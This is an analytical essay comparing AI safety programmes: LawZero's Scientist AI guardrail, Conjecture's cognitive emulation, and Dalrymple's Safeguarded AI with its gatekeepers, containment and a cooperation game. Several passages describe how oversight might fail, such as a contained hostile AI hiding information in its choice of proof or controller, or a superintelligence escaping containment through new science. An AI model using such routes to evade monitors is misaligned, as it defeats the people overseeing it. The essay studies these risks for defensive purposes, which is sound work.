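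The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or dangers that the data don't reveal. It also leaves out hostile prompts and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio's claim in the interview that similar mathematics protects the agent therefore goes beyond what the July paper proves.

Extending the proof to an agent will be difficult because of the agent's search. The argument that R is small relies on dangerous outcomes needing many coordinated errors, and an honest predictor's errors are scattered. A search can coordinate errors by selecting whichever wrong estimates help with the goal, even if nothing in the predictor connects them. A proof for the agent would have to show that joint training prevents this.

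Even a complete proof would cover only harm the AI causes of its own accord. Somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the agent to fend for itself. A small group could also use a perfectly obedient AI to watch the population, shape public opinion and defeat its rivals. Bengio now thinks such a concentration of power is probably more likely than a loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. An agent may increase this danger more than a predictor would. A dictator who gets plans from a predictor still needs officials and soldiers to carry them out, some of whom may refuse.

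Bengio proposes to address these dangers with a treaty in which countries that develop advanced AI agree to do it safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. He would start with a coalition of democracies and hopes it would eventually include the whole world. Wiblin objected that twenty governments could join forces to oppress everyone else, or that their leaders could use the AI against their own citizens. Bengio replied that the members would need a clear contract and that no arrangement is guaranteed to work.

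### Money, time and ability

At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropists, while the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions. Bengio said that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, more than a small nonprofit could pay. He planned to use the money LawZero had for a proof of concept and then persuade companies or governments to fund the rest.

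On 27 July, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero will use to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C (LawZero, 2026). This is the "hundreds of millions" that Bengio had predicted, and it should pay for much better experiments, though it is still well short of the billions.

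The announcement also gave a different impression of the project than the interview did. It listed guardrails, faster science and a better understanding of AI's risks as the expected uses. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described Scientist AI as an alternative to autonomous agents that might escape control. The German government, which is paying for it as an alternative to agents, might not expect the programme to end with an agent.

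Time may be a bigger problem than money. Bengio said the agentic version might take "more years than months", and companies are already selling agents. He wants to have something useful ready whenever time runs out, so LawZero would start with a rough guardrail, probably by adapting an existing open model. Companies could add it to their own monitors to reduce the risk while work on the agent continued. But the proof requires training from scratch, so this first version would not have the guarantee, though Bengio thinks it would probably be fine anyway.

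Bengio didn't claim that the agent would be ready in time. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying would make it irrational not to try. This is a good reason to fund the work, but not evidence of how likely the work is to succeed. Wiblin pointed out that many safety researchers would rather patch existing systems. If patches cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10 points. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his programme would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. A slowdown would also help him, and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

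Bengio expects his system to be at least as capable as ordinary models of the same size. It could use the same kinds of network and much of the same data, and the companies' improvements in areas such as memory would carry over. It would also have to reason in explicit steps, each with its own probability. He thinks a system that learns causes will cope better when the world changes, because causes stay the same even when appearances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to what they already do.

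LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to settle the matter. In one, it would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion weights, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, it would train a larger existing model further with the Scientist AI method and track whether deception falls without a loss of ability. The only result Bengio mentioned in the interview was that most open models scored worse on standard tests after LawZero trained them even slightly further, on any data. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests, in which case a falling score might not mean that the new method had damaged the model.

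Caution could also make the system less useful. Where data are scarce, the predictor should give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which Bengio considers a virtue. But an agent with uncertain harm estimates has to reject many actions, and much of the work businesses want done involves people, about whom there are few verified facts. Bengio expects the first customers to come from fields where reliability matters most. Wiblin had suggested banking and the military.

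A reader called Linch raised a different doubt in a comment on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an episode summary that 80,000 Hours posted on a discussion forum. Linch worried less about what a truth-seeking system would know than about what it could do. In a war, an AI that only tells soldiers where to aim would lose to one that fires the weapons itself. The agentic version is meant to close that gap, but Linch didn't see how it could act as well as its rivals without direct reinforcement learning. Gwern's economic argument supports the same doubt. Bengio thinks the system can learn to act well enough from records of other agents' actions and from experiments chosen for what they would teach, but nobody has yet shown this.

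### Whether the predictor is still a bridge

The predictor is still a bridge in this plan. LawZero would use it as a purely non-agentic system only for a time, then build the agent from the same network. The guardrail is meant to reduce the danger until the agent is ready. Moving to the agent needs no new kind of network, but it is still a significant step because the published proof doesn't cover the agent.

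In the 2025 proposal for using Scientist AI as a bridge, researchers would ask it whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and the answer might be no. In the programme Bengio described in 2026, the predictor itself becomes the agent, and development doesn't have to wait for that answer. Researchers could still ask the predictor first, and Linch hoped they would. If it gave a plan for superintelligence an 88.5 percent chance of ending in doom, people might drop the plan. Michael Dickens, another reader, expected only a few people to do so. He thought many others would ask the predictor how to build a superintelligence, and some would hear the warning and build one anyway, to get there before reckless people do.

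Bengio's reason for building an agent has changed as well. The 2025 paper described a safe superintelligent agent as a possible defence against a rogue one. In the interview, he instead pointed to what the world is "demanding and building". If governments adopted something like Aguirre's liability rules, demand for highly autonomous agents might shrink, and LawZero would have less reason to go beyond the predictor and the guardrail.

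The agent wouldn't be an end state by itself, because other developers could still build unsafe ones, but it might make a treaty easier to reach. If Bengio's agent were as good as its rivals, signatories would have less reason to cheat than under a ban on agents, and governments could demand proof of safety without putting their own companies at a serious disadvantage. Bengio expects most companies to choose the safe design if they lose nothing by it, but he still wants regulation for those that don't.

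Having such an agent would also make security more important. Someone who stole it would only have to remove the guardrail, whereas someone who stole a predictor would have to build a working agent around it, which companies took several years to learn to do with language models.

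## Cognitive emulation: bounded systems as research assistants

LawZero tries to make AI safe by starting from a predictor that has no goals. The London company Conjecture instead proposed restricting how an AI reasons and how capable it can become. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022 to work on alignment, and in February 2023 it announced cognitive emulation, or CoEm, as its new main line of research.

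Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The company thought such systems would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI. It planned to use them as research assistants on the way to a full solution, so cognitive emulation began as a bridge.

### Magic and the human range

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Companies usually give their models new abilities by adding Magic. They train a larger network with more computing power, and the network develops methods that its makers can't follow. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where each piece is and why it is there. It took this idea from the programming language Rust, which by default prevents programs from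 using memory unsafely. Programmers who need to switch off this protection must mark the code where they do so, so anyone looking for a memory error knows where to check first.

The bound is a limit on ability that developers could predict before running the system. Users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after OpenAI released it, so nobody could have listed in advance what it was unable to do. With a much stronger model, developers might cross from harmless abilities to dangerous ones without noticing. Conjecture hoped to avoid this by keeping its systems to roughly human ability. It reasoned that, although human minds aren't especially safe, people know fairly well how they go wrong and have built laws and workplaces that can cope with them.

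A CoEm would copy the steps of human reasoning and ignore the biology of the brain. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", whether a neural network or ordinary code carries out each step. It contrasted this with uploading, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer. People might trust an upload because they trust the person and the copying process, even though the simulation itself would be as opaque as any other large network. They would trust a CoEm because they could see how it works.

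Conjecture proposed a test of whether someone has built a CoEm. If CoEms replace some of the people in an office, or in any other system that relies on people, the system should work much as before.

This test conflicts with another part of the proposal. Conjecture expected that developers could leave out most human emotions, desires and values, so that a user could assign the system almost any task. But a clerk who receives an illegal order may refuse it out of conscience or fear of prison, and offices depend on such refusals. Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that laws assume people have emotional and cultural limits on their behaviour and want to preserve themselves. A CoEm without these traits could have the clerk's abilities and still fail the test.

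One reader of the proposal, an average club player, pointed out a difficulty with the chess example. He said he finds most of his good moves through an intuition that he trained on many games and puzzles and can't pass on to anyone else. He thought that AlphaZero, a neural network that taught itself chess, played in much the same way. A system that played chess well for the same reasons he does would therefore contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture accepted that some Magic would remain, so the agenda depends on how much of human thinking people can write down as explicit steps. Another reader doubted that human ability is a fixed limit, since people were bad at arithmetic until they invented a better way of writing numbers.

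### A research task in checkable pieces

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI. Several readers said they couldn't judge the proposal without them, and one called it a wish more than a research agenda. Another asked why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI secret. Conjecture would presumably answer that a method for building capable systems from well-understood parts could also help its competitors build more capable systems.

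Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gives a somewhat clearer outline. The company would build a library of small programs, each able to do one job about as well as a person. It would train language models for specific jobs and use them sparingly, with ordinary software and people doing the rest. When someone needed a new ability, a person working with the system would add a part for it. Conjecture ruled out both autonomous agents and training one large network to handle a whole task.

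Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to answer honestly also makes it flatter its users less, and there are 200 relevant papers.

| Step | Who or what does it | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question and what would count as an answer | The researcher | Everything |
| Read the papers and fill in a short form for each | A language model | Each form against its paper |
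| Drop the weakest studies and combine the others | An ordinary program | The code and the arithmetic |
| Suggest why the studies disagree | A language model | Whether each suggestion fits the results |
| Choose the next experiment | The researcher | The reasons for the choice |

If the model misreads 2 percent of the papers, four forms are wrong. A researcher who checks 50 forms at random has about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. If she does, she knows which step went wrong and can check the remaining forms or rewrite the instructions for that step. If a single model had written the whole review, she might notice an odd conclusion, but she could not trace the mistake this way.

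The fourth step is harder to check. The researcher can test every explanation the model offers, but the right one may not be among them. She could split the step again by having the model list every difference between the studies and having a program test which differences go with different results. She could then inspect more of the work, but the list would still come from an opaque model. Making that list is also the step closest to having an idea, which is what people most want from a research assistant.

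How much harm an opaque component can do depends on what it is allowed to return. A model that fills in a five-field form can get those five fields wrong, but a model that returns a program for the computer to run can do whatever that program has permission to do. Careful design can therefore keep a very capable model within narrow limits, but the surrounding software sets those limits, and they weaken each time a developer lets the model return something longer and less structured.

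### What the assistants were for

Conjecture expected people to use bounded systems to solve the hard problems that stand between them and the end of the risk period. Its two examples were faster progress in epistemology (the study of how people come to know things) and more formal solutions to alignment that would work for superintelligence. It thought this could end the acute risk period "before the first AGI is deployed". The plan has roughly four steps:

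- People build systems of about human ability and can direct them to whatever task they choose.
- The systems greatly speed up alignment research.
- The research produces a method that works even for superintelligence.
- The people who build the most powerful AI use the method, and nobody releases a dangerous agent first.

Conjecture's proposal covers the first three steps but offers little on the fourth, the one that would end the danger. Its assistants would mainly produce knowledge, which a reckless company can ignore, whereas MIRI's minimal AGI was supposed to end the risk period by carrying out concrete engineering tasks.

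Conjecture also described its approach as a slower way to reach AGI, and compared it with an earlier period in chess, when Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which came later, is far stronger and in some ways simpler. If CoEm is slower for the same reason, someone has to hold back the faster method while the assistants do their research, and the proposal doesn't identify who. A reader who broadly favoured the idea raised this objection, because he expected Conjecture's project to take 10 to 15 years and ordinary machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. He wanted a plan for delay, including controls on computing power and better safety tests. His estimate partly reflected a belief that Conjecture meant to model the brain, which it had ruled out, but the need for a delay doesn't depend on that belief.

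Other readers doubted that human-level assistants would speed up research enough. One of them argued that a single system working at human speed gives a laboratory nothing it couldn't get by hiring somebody. A thousand systems, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million years of work in one year, but he regarded that as a completely different kind of system, with new dangers that building it from human-level parts does not rule out. Conjecture's own test seems to support him, since people know how an office of a thousand workers behaves but have no experience of one that does a million years of work in a year.

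A moderate speed-up might avoid this, but the time people need to check the work limits how large the speed-up can be. Suppose a person needs an hour to check what an assistant produces in the equivalent of an eight-hour day. In one working day, that person can check eight days of assistants' work, so the team can go at most eight times as fast, no matter how many assistants it runs. To go a hundred times as fast, the person would have to check each day's work in under five minutes. An eightfold gain would still be very valuable. To get more, people would have to check less or find work that is much quicker to check than to do, such as a formal proof. It is also an open question whether such assistants can do alignment research at all.

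One reader asked how the plan differed from building an aligned AI to align the next one, the strategy that worries Bengio and Aguirre. The difference is that Conjecture wouldn't need to know its assistants' goals if it could predict the limits of what they can do. That would be an advantage if the limits held, but neither the February proposal nor the July introduction includes an experiment showing that they do.

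Even a perfectly bounded, obedient assistant could let a malicious or careless user cause a disaster, so Conjecture described CoEm as replacing the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of misuse. It claimed only that CoEm would make a good outcome possible, whereas it said the existing approach always ends in catastrophe, even with careful users.

### The 2024 roadmap

Nearly two years after the first proposal, Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented CoEm as the last stage of a plan to improve software in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They define cognitive software as programs that carry out instructions you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They argue that in most fields people have to understand smaller things before they can build bigger ones, but AI developers can get more ability from more data and computing power without understanding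 anything new. Developers can test the finished network, but they can't test its parts separately the way they can with ordinary code.

The plan has five phases, though work on several of them would overlap:

1. Conjecture would provide the basic infrastructure. Its platform, tactics.dev, lets anyone write a small AI program, sometimes only a line long, and makes it available to other software without further setup.
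2. It would develop CTAC, a programming language for software that relies on language models. One inspiration was the language in which mathematicians write proofs for a proof-checking program called Coq. It has a command that tries a step and, if the step fails, restores everything to how it was before. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI, including one that stops a program until a person has looked at its recent steps.
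3. It would scale "horizontally", by combining many small programs so that the system can do more kinds of task.
4. It would scale "vertically", by teaching the underlying model to do harder tasks while keeping track of what it learns.
5. It would write programs that follow human reasoning, which is cognitive emulation proper.

Their example for the third phase is Voyager, an experiment in which GPT-4 learned to play the computer game Minecraft. GPT-4 acted in the game only by writing short programs, which the experimenters called skills. Later skills could reuse earlier ones, so the system became more capable while its underlying model stayed the same, and a person could read everything it had learned.

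Leahy and Alfour concede that a similar system with control of a keyboard and mouse would be unsafe by default, because nothing would limit what it might learn to do. They think people could make it manageable by measuring how complicated and readable each skill is. People could also review a program before it runs, pause it while it runs, or examine the record afterwards. Only reviewing and pausing can help in time to prevent catastrophic harm.

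Voyager's first skills were sensible, such as crafting a chest or mining coal. Later it wrote near-duplicates and oddly specific programs, including one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. A person can read any one of these programs, but a library of thousands would be as hard to understand as bad software written by people. Leahy and Alfour regard this as the central problem of the third phase. They propose stricter programming languages, better tools for finding errors and, eventually, reliable reviews by AI. AI reviews would make checking less work, but they would also put Magic into the part of the system meant to limit it.

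The fourth phase, on which the bound depends most, deals with the opaque model itself. Developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, test how the model had generalised from it, and undo the change if the model had learned something unwanted. For example, a model trained on code might learn human psychology from programmers' comments. Developers who started from an already trained model wouldn't know what else it had learned. Ideally, they would therefore start with an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns of language and reasoning without facts, and add only the facts a job requires.

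Leahy and Alfour described this work as highly speculative. They also claimed significant progress and said they knew how to finish, but gave no results. Conjecture couldn't afford to train an empty model, so it studied how existing models change with further training. That may show how a model generalises from a new fact, but it can't fully show what the model already knew. Until somebody solves this problem, a developer can limit what a model returns but can't say with confidence what the model can do.

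The final phase would turn expert intuition into reusable programs. Mathematicians, for example, have many techniques for attacking difficult proofs, which they mostly pass on by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour would consider it a major milestone if people could describe such techniques precisely enough for software to apply them. This is the closest they come to answering the chess player's objection. Where experts can put an intuition into words, a CoEm can use it in a form people can read. Nobody knows how much expertise can be put into words, and Leahy and Alfour expected some tasks, such as those that depend on style, to be too painful to code.

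### From a step towards alignment to a way of using AI

The roadmap has a different purpose from the 2023 proposal. Leahy and Alfour hope for economic and scientific abundance, with AI that people can audit and fit into existing institutions, and they don't present CoEms as assistants for solving the alignment of superintelligence. They think programming language design already addresses much of what people call alignment, because it is the study of how to tell a computer what you want and have it do that.

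They also reverse the order of events. In 2023, the assistants' research was meant to help end the risk period. In 2024, Leahy and Alfour write that their plan assumes humanity makes "the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI", meaning superintelligence. They refer to *A Narrow Path* for the policy that would bring this about. Aguirre also endorses that proposal, which calls for international control of frontier AI. Governments would first have to remove the greatest danger, and people would then use CoEm to benefit from AI while staying in charge.

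The change began before 2024. In July 2023, Conjecture described general systems made up of people, AI and ordinary software that would be less powerful than superintelligence, "and this is the point". It promised to keep humans in control "the whole way", but it still gave solving alignment as its mission and called CoEm its near-term approach.

It is hard to tell how far the founders had changed their minds. The July introduction and the roadmap were partly addressed to customers, and a software developer deciding whether to try tactics.dev has little reason to care about the alignment of superintelligence. The phrase "not straight for ASI" also leaves room to build it later. But the roadmap ends with CoEm. On paper, the plan had moved most of the way from a bridge to an end state, provided that a ban or treaty was already in force.

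This makes the 2024 plan more consistent, because CoEm no longer has to compete with a faster method. But it also makes CoEm less important to ending the risk. Like Aguirre's tools, CoEm would mainly help by making a treaty easier to accept.

### Competitors, customers and one company

Critics of the 2023 proposal compared it with the AI that researchers built by hand before neural networks became dominant. Those researchers also wanted systems made of explicit, understandable steps, and for decades they got much less out of them than others later got from opaque networks. But CoEm can use neural networks for the steps nobody knows how to write, so it can benefit when the networks improve. Leahy and Alfour thought existing language models were already powerful enough for horizontal scaling to achieve a lot. If developers instead keep replacing those models with newer and larger ones, the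 system will improve mainly because it contains more Magic.

Another commenter thought Conjecture had started about seven years too late to produce a competitive AGI. A reader replied that a rival group began sequencing the human genome years after the original project and finished at about the same time. The comparison doesn't fit CoEm well, because the rival group had a faster method and Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

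Competitiveness matters less if customers have reasons to prefer a weaker system. Conjecture pointed out that when a language model gives a wrong answer, the user may not notice, and can do little about it if they do. With a CoEm, the user could read the steps and correct the faulty one. Companies that have to justify their decisions might pay for that. Leahy and Alfour imagine Facebook engineers writing a rule by hand that makes members of an ethnic minority less visible to other users. A court could find the rule and the people responsible for it, but when a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm.

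The law could therefore plausibly drive adoption, if courts and regulators refuse to accept that excuse. Without such pressure, many customers would probably choose whichever system does more for them, as they have with agents. One commenter asked whether the plan relied on lawmakers banning large networks that do everything themselves. Another thought the human-level limit would be easy to turn into a law, because a legislator could require that an AI do nothing that a company couldn't pay an employee to do. That rule is easy to understand, but to enforce it, an inspector would need to measure everything a system can do, and Conjecture was still trying to develop the ability to predict and measure this.

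The agenda also depended heavily on one small company. A critic argued that small research groups usually contribute most by producing parts that others can add to their own systems, such as tools for inspecting networks, whereas CoEm would have almost no effect unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Someone else answered that a field with no proven method should welcome unusual projects, even ones that will probably achieve nothing, because others are unlikely to try them. This is a good argument for funding such a project but a much weaker one for secrecy, which makes it hard for anyone to continue the work if the company stops.

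Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction, so he is working on the restriction that the roadmap took for granted. A copy of Conjecture's research page that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 still described CoEm as the company's agenda, but an unchanged page is weak evidence that the research continues.

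Other developers could adopt some of the roadmap's methods without Conjecture. They can give each model a narrow job, limit what it may return, and have someone read its programs before they run. A company could also apply these methods to its agents, though this would slow them down somewhat. The fourth phase would be much harder for others to take over, because Conjecture hasn't published its methods for predicting what a model will learn and never had the money to train an empty model.

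## Safeguarded AI in 2024: gatekeepers and a cooperative path out of the risk period

David Dalrymple's approach requires a proof that whatever an AI builds is safe, but lets the AI itself stay opaque. Conjecture, by contrast, hoped to limit what an AI could do by keeping its reasoning readable. Dalrymple first described his approach in December 2022, in the post on an Open Agency Architecture that called for a stop-gap AI to end the risk period. In 2024 the approach became the basis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

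### The 2022 design

Dalrymple's design shares its name with an idea of Drexler's. Drexler proposed dividing planning, decisions, execution and auditing into separate roles that are accountable to one another, instead of merging them into one opaque process. Very capable AI models could fill any of these roles, so the arrangement doesn't depend on the models being weak.

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, separated learning about the world from planning and acting. AI services would help scientists build a formal model of the world, and help representatives of different groups express what they want in the model's terms. A planner would look for policies that serve these wishes, and a program would choose a fair compromise. The representatives would then read reports on what would happen with and without the policy, and decide together whether to go ahead. A system would act only if they approved,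 and would pass detailed tasks to short-lived helpers.

Whether this system could end the risk period depended on four hypotheses:

- People can build a world model that they understand as well as they understand existing science, and that covers enough of the world for the task.
- People can list some features of the future such that humanity will very probably survive if a plan keeps all of them within bounds.
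- A program can prove how well a trained policy performs against the model, and this becomes possible soon enough to attract a large enough coalition.
- Developers can limit a policy to a fixed period, so that it avoids locking the world into one arrangement.

Dalrymple thought all four were plausible. He also expected people to notice before deployment if one of them was false, which would make the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

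Critics in the comments said the design avoided the hard part of alignment. Dalrymple agreed, if the hard part meant building a system that humanity would happily defer to forever. He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as moral agents, but he feared that unless another project produced a defensive AI in the meantime, somebody would build AGI before anyone knew how to make such agents. His first powerful system was therefore a bridge to them, although it would end the risk period before they existed.

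*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained the design in 2023. One of its writers later commented that the plan was the only one that could produce an AI able to end the risk period by a true pivotal act. The writer valued the plan mainly because people could carry it out somewhat more ethically and democratically than other pivotal acts.

### How a gatekeeper would run an electricity grid

The 2024 plan replaces the single planner with many special-purpose systems. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) starts from the limits of ordinary testing. Companies test a model on a finite set of prompts, and passing those tests is little evidence of how it will handle other prompts. Even for conditions the tests cover, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple wants a bound that holds for every starting condition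 in an infinite family, which requires a proof.

One of Dalrymple's examples is balancing an electricity grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and this gets harder as wind and solar replace power stations that operators can turn up and down. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he put the cost of balancing at about £3 billion a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier. AI could save much of this by deciding when to charge and discharge batteries, but operators reasonably don't trust existing AI to do it. The steps below are Dalrymple's, and most of the grid details are illustrative.

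The work begins with a world model, a mathematical description of the power stations, lines, batteries and customers. Engineers write it with help from AI models of about human ability, which read network drawings, measurements and scientific papers. People review every change the AI models propose, much as programmers review one another's code. The world model uses probabilities where good statistics exist, as for cloud cover. Where they don't, as with an attacker who might open a switch, it includes only the range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for the worst case in that range.

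The engineers and the people affected then agree on a safety specification. Dalrymple's example is roughly that the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been safe if it had done nothing. For a grid, the specification would have to compare the AI with the operators it replaces. If "doing nothing" meant leaving the grid without any control, the grid would soon collapse, and the AI could then do almost any amount of damage without breaking the rule.

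This rule counts the harm that the AI introduces without subtracting the harm it prevents. Suppose the AI cuts power to one district during a storm to keep it on in three others. If all four would have lost power under the old operators, nobody is worse off because of the AI. If only the other three would have lost power, the AI has harmed the people in the first district, even though fewer people lose power overall.

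Next, developers use reinforcement learning to adapt a powerful AI model into a controller, a neural network whose behaviour is easy to prove things about. During training, they can block actions that a verifier would reject. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, they can add that situation to the training data.

Another copy of the frontier model searches for the proof. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program check the result. Similarly, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. The checking program should be simple enough for people to verify themselves, so that they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. A dishonest AI could waste their time, but it couldn't get a false proof past a checker that works correctly.

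Dalrymple added a further safeguard for the time when the controller is running. Nobody can examine every state of the grid in advance, since 300 switches that can each be open or closed have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The engineers therefore also install a much smaller backup controller, whose only job is to keep the grid stable. In the interview, Dalrymple used the word "gatekeeper" for the check that decides between the two controllers. (In the thesis, it means the whole process.)

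Suppose the main controller proposes emptying the batteries at five o'clock, when electricity is expensive. The gatekeeper calculates the probability that the grid would then reach a state from which the backup couldn't rescue it, for example if the largest power station failed. If that probability is too high, the gatekeeper blocks the action and hands control to the backup, which keeps the batteries charged and loses some money. The grid was recoverable before the proposal, so the backup can still take over in time. Engineers can repeat this argument from one step to the next to show that the grid will stay recoverable, except for the small risk they allow at each step.

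The risks allowed at each check add up, as they do with Scientist AI's guardrail. If the gatekeeper checks once a minute and the limit for a year is 1 in 10,000, each of the 525,600 checks can allow a risk of only about 2 in 10 billion. No operator could confirm a risk that small from experience, so the estimate has to come from the world model, which must be right about very rare events.

### Containing the AI that does the work

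The models that talk to engineers would stay at about human level, but the ones that search for proofs and controllers could be far more capable than people. Dalrymple assumes that these more capable models might be hostile. He would run them on formally verified hardware and operating systems, so that information could enter or leave only through an approved channel.

People would give the contained AI a precisely stated problem with one best solution. The AI would have to produce the solution and a proof that it is correct and unique. A checker inside the box would test the proof. Only the solution would leave the box, because a proof can be written in many ways and the AI could hide a message in the way it chose.

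Uniqueness matters for the same reason. If a million controllers met the conditions equally well, the AI's choice among them could carry about 20 bits of hidden information, but it would carry none if only one controller did. Scientist AI relies on a similar idea when it gives the one correct probability, but Dalrymple applies it to an AI he doesn't trust.

A neural network has so many parameters that a unique best network may be hard to define, and Dalrymple would accept a nearly unique one with a limit on the information that gets out. But even one bit could do harm, because a hostile AI choosing between two controllers could pick the one with a weakness that the world model leaves out.

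### Defence first, agents afterwards

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to a worldwide scientific consensus on four points. Dalrymple called this the programme's "aspirational theory of change":

- Developers can use frontier AI only inside systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees.
- These systems can eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
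- People can reach that point in less than 15 years, after which it will be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents".
- In the meantime, the systems can earn more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn.

He argued that if the leading developers and governments believed all four, each would have a reason to follow the safe path as long as the others did.

In this plan, better defences end the risk period, and superhuman agents come afterwards. A gatekeeper protects only the systems that people put behind it, so the grid controller contributes little to the defence except money and experience. Most of the protection would come from other products of the same method. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple mentioned software and computer chips without exploitable faults, cheaper antibody medicines, and factories that make pathogen monitors for every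 airliner. These would protect people against attacks by somebody else's AI as well as their own.

In the interview, he placed this work in a middle period of AI development. The main danger now is that people misuse AI, and companies deal with it by monitoring and making their safeguards harder to bypass. In the middle period, AI will be too dangerous to connect to the internet but not too clever to contain. In the last period, containment will fail, because an AI might discover new science that invalidates the assumptions behind it. People will then need what he calls ambitious alignment, an AI that behaves well in any situation.

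He guessed that the middle period would last six or seven years if nobody slowed down. The defence work would take around ten to thirteen years, even if the programme succeeded. The plan therefore depends on the leading developers agreeing to postpone full superintelligence by several years.

It also isn't clear that defence would be enough in the last period. If a superintelligence could escape containment by discovering new science, it could presumably get past hardened software and pathogen monitors that way too. The thesis treats good defences as sufficient for releasing superhuman agents, but the interview suggests that people would still have to solve alignment first. The two accounts are compatible if people learn to align the agents before releasing them, which would make the plan a bridge with a safer waiting period than most. If the released agents might be misaligned, the plan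 works only if the claim Carlsmith calls "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" is false.

### When both sides would choose the slow path

An appendix to the thesis contains a small game that shows when an agreement to wait might hold. Two players, such as two governments, each choose between mainstream AI and AI used only with safety guarantees. Winning the race with mainstream AI that stays under control is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both players. The other assumptions are:

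- Mainstream AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the safe design has a 0.6 percent chance.
- If both players choose the same design, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the race. If only one chooses the safe design, it has a 5 percent chance.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI that stays under control keeps 10 percent of the winner's value. A player who loses to the safe design keeps 99 percent, because Dalrymple expects its developers to share the benefits.
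- The safe design earns only a fraction α₀ of the full value for the first T years, while people end the risk period, and the full value after that.
- Both players value a benefit 5.33 percent less for each year they have to wait for it. This was the American central bank's interest rate at the time.

The overall value of the safe design, compared with mainstream AI that stays under control, is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533

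Here γᵀ is the share of all future value that comes after year T. It is 0.21 when T is 30 and 0.59 when T is 10.

A figure in the thesis places three points on this scale. Dalrymple thought that in 2024 people believed the safe path would take 30 years and earn 3 percent of the value. He expected a successful programme to change those estimates to 13 years and 6 percent. He expected the true numbers to be about 10 years and 20 percent, though the appendix uses 16.9 percent in its calculations.

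For the player whose estimates are 30 years and 3 percent, α is 0.03 × 0.79 + 0.21, or about 0.23. If both players choose the safe design, each gets about 0.23. If this player chooses mainstream AI while the rival chooses the safe design, the player has a 95 percent chance of winning the race and then a 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is worth 0.475. The small chance of losing to the safe design adds about 0.01, for a total of about 0.49, so mainstream AI is clearly better for this player.

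If the rival chooses mainstream AI, a player with the safe design will probably lose and keep 10 percent of the value if there is no catastrophe, so the safe design is worth only about 0.06. Mainstream AI is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The player wouldn't want an agreement either, because racing is worth 0.28 and cooperating only 0.23. Game theorists call this a deadlock.

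With 10 years and 16.9 percent, α rises to about 0.66, and the player's best choice becomes whatever the rival chooses. If the rival chooses the safe design, the player gets 0.66 for doing the same and 0.51 for choosing mainstream AI. If the rival chooses mainstream AI, the player gets 0.28 for doing the same and 0.08 for choosing the safe design. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

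| What the player gets when | 30 years, 3 percent | 13 years, 6 percent | 10 years, 16.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the safe design | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Only the rival chooses it | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Only the player chooses it | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Neither chooses it | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Kind of game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The prisoner's dilemma lies between the deadlock and the stag hunt. Both players would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it. In this model, that happens when α is between about 0.28 and 0.51. For example, on a 20-year path that earns 5 percent, cooperation is worth 0.38 to each player and racing is worth 0.28, but a player who defects alone gets 0.49. An agreement would then need penalties or policing, whereas in a stag hunt the players mainly need to be sure that the other will cooperate.

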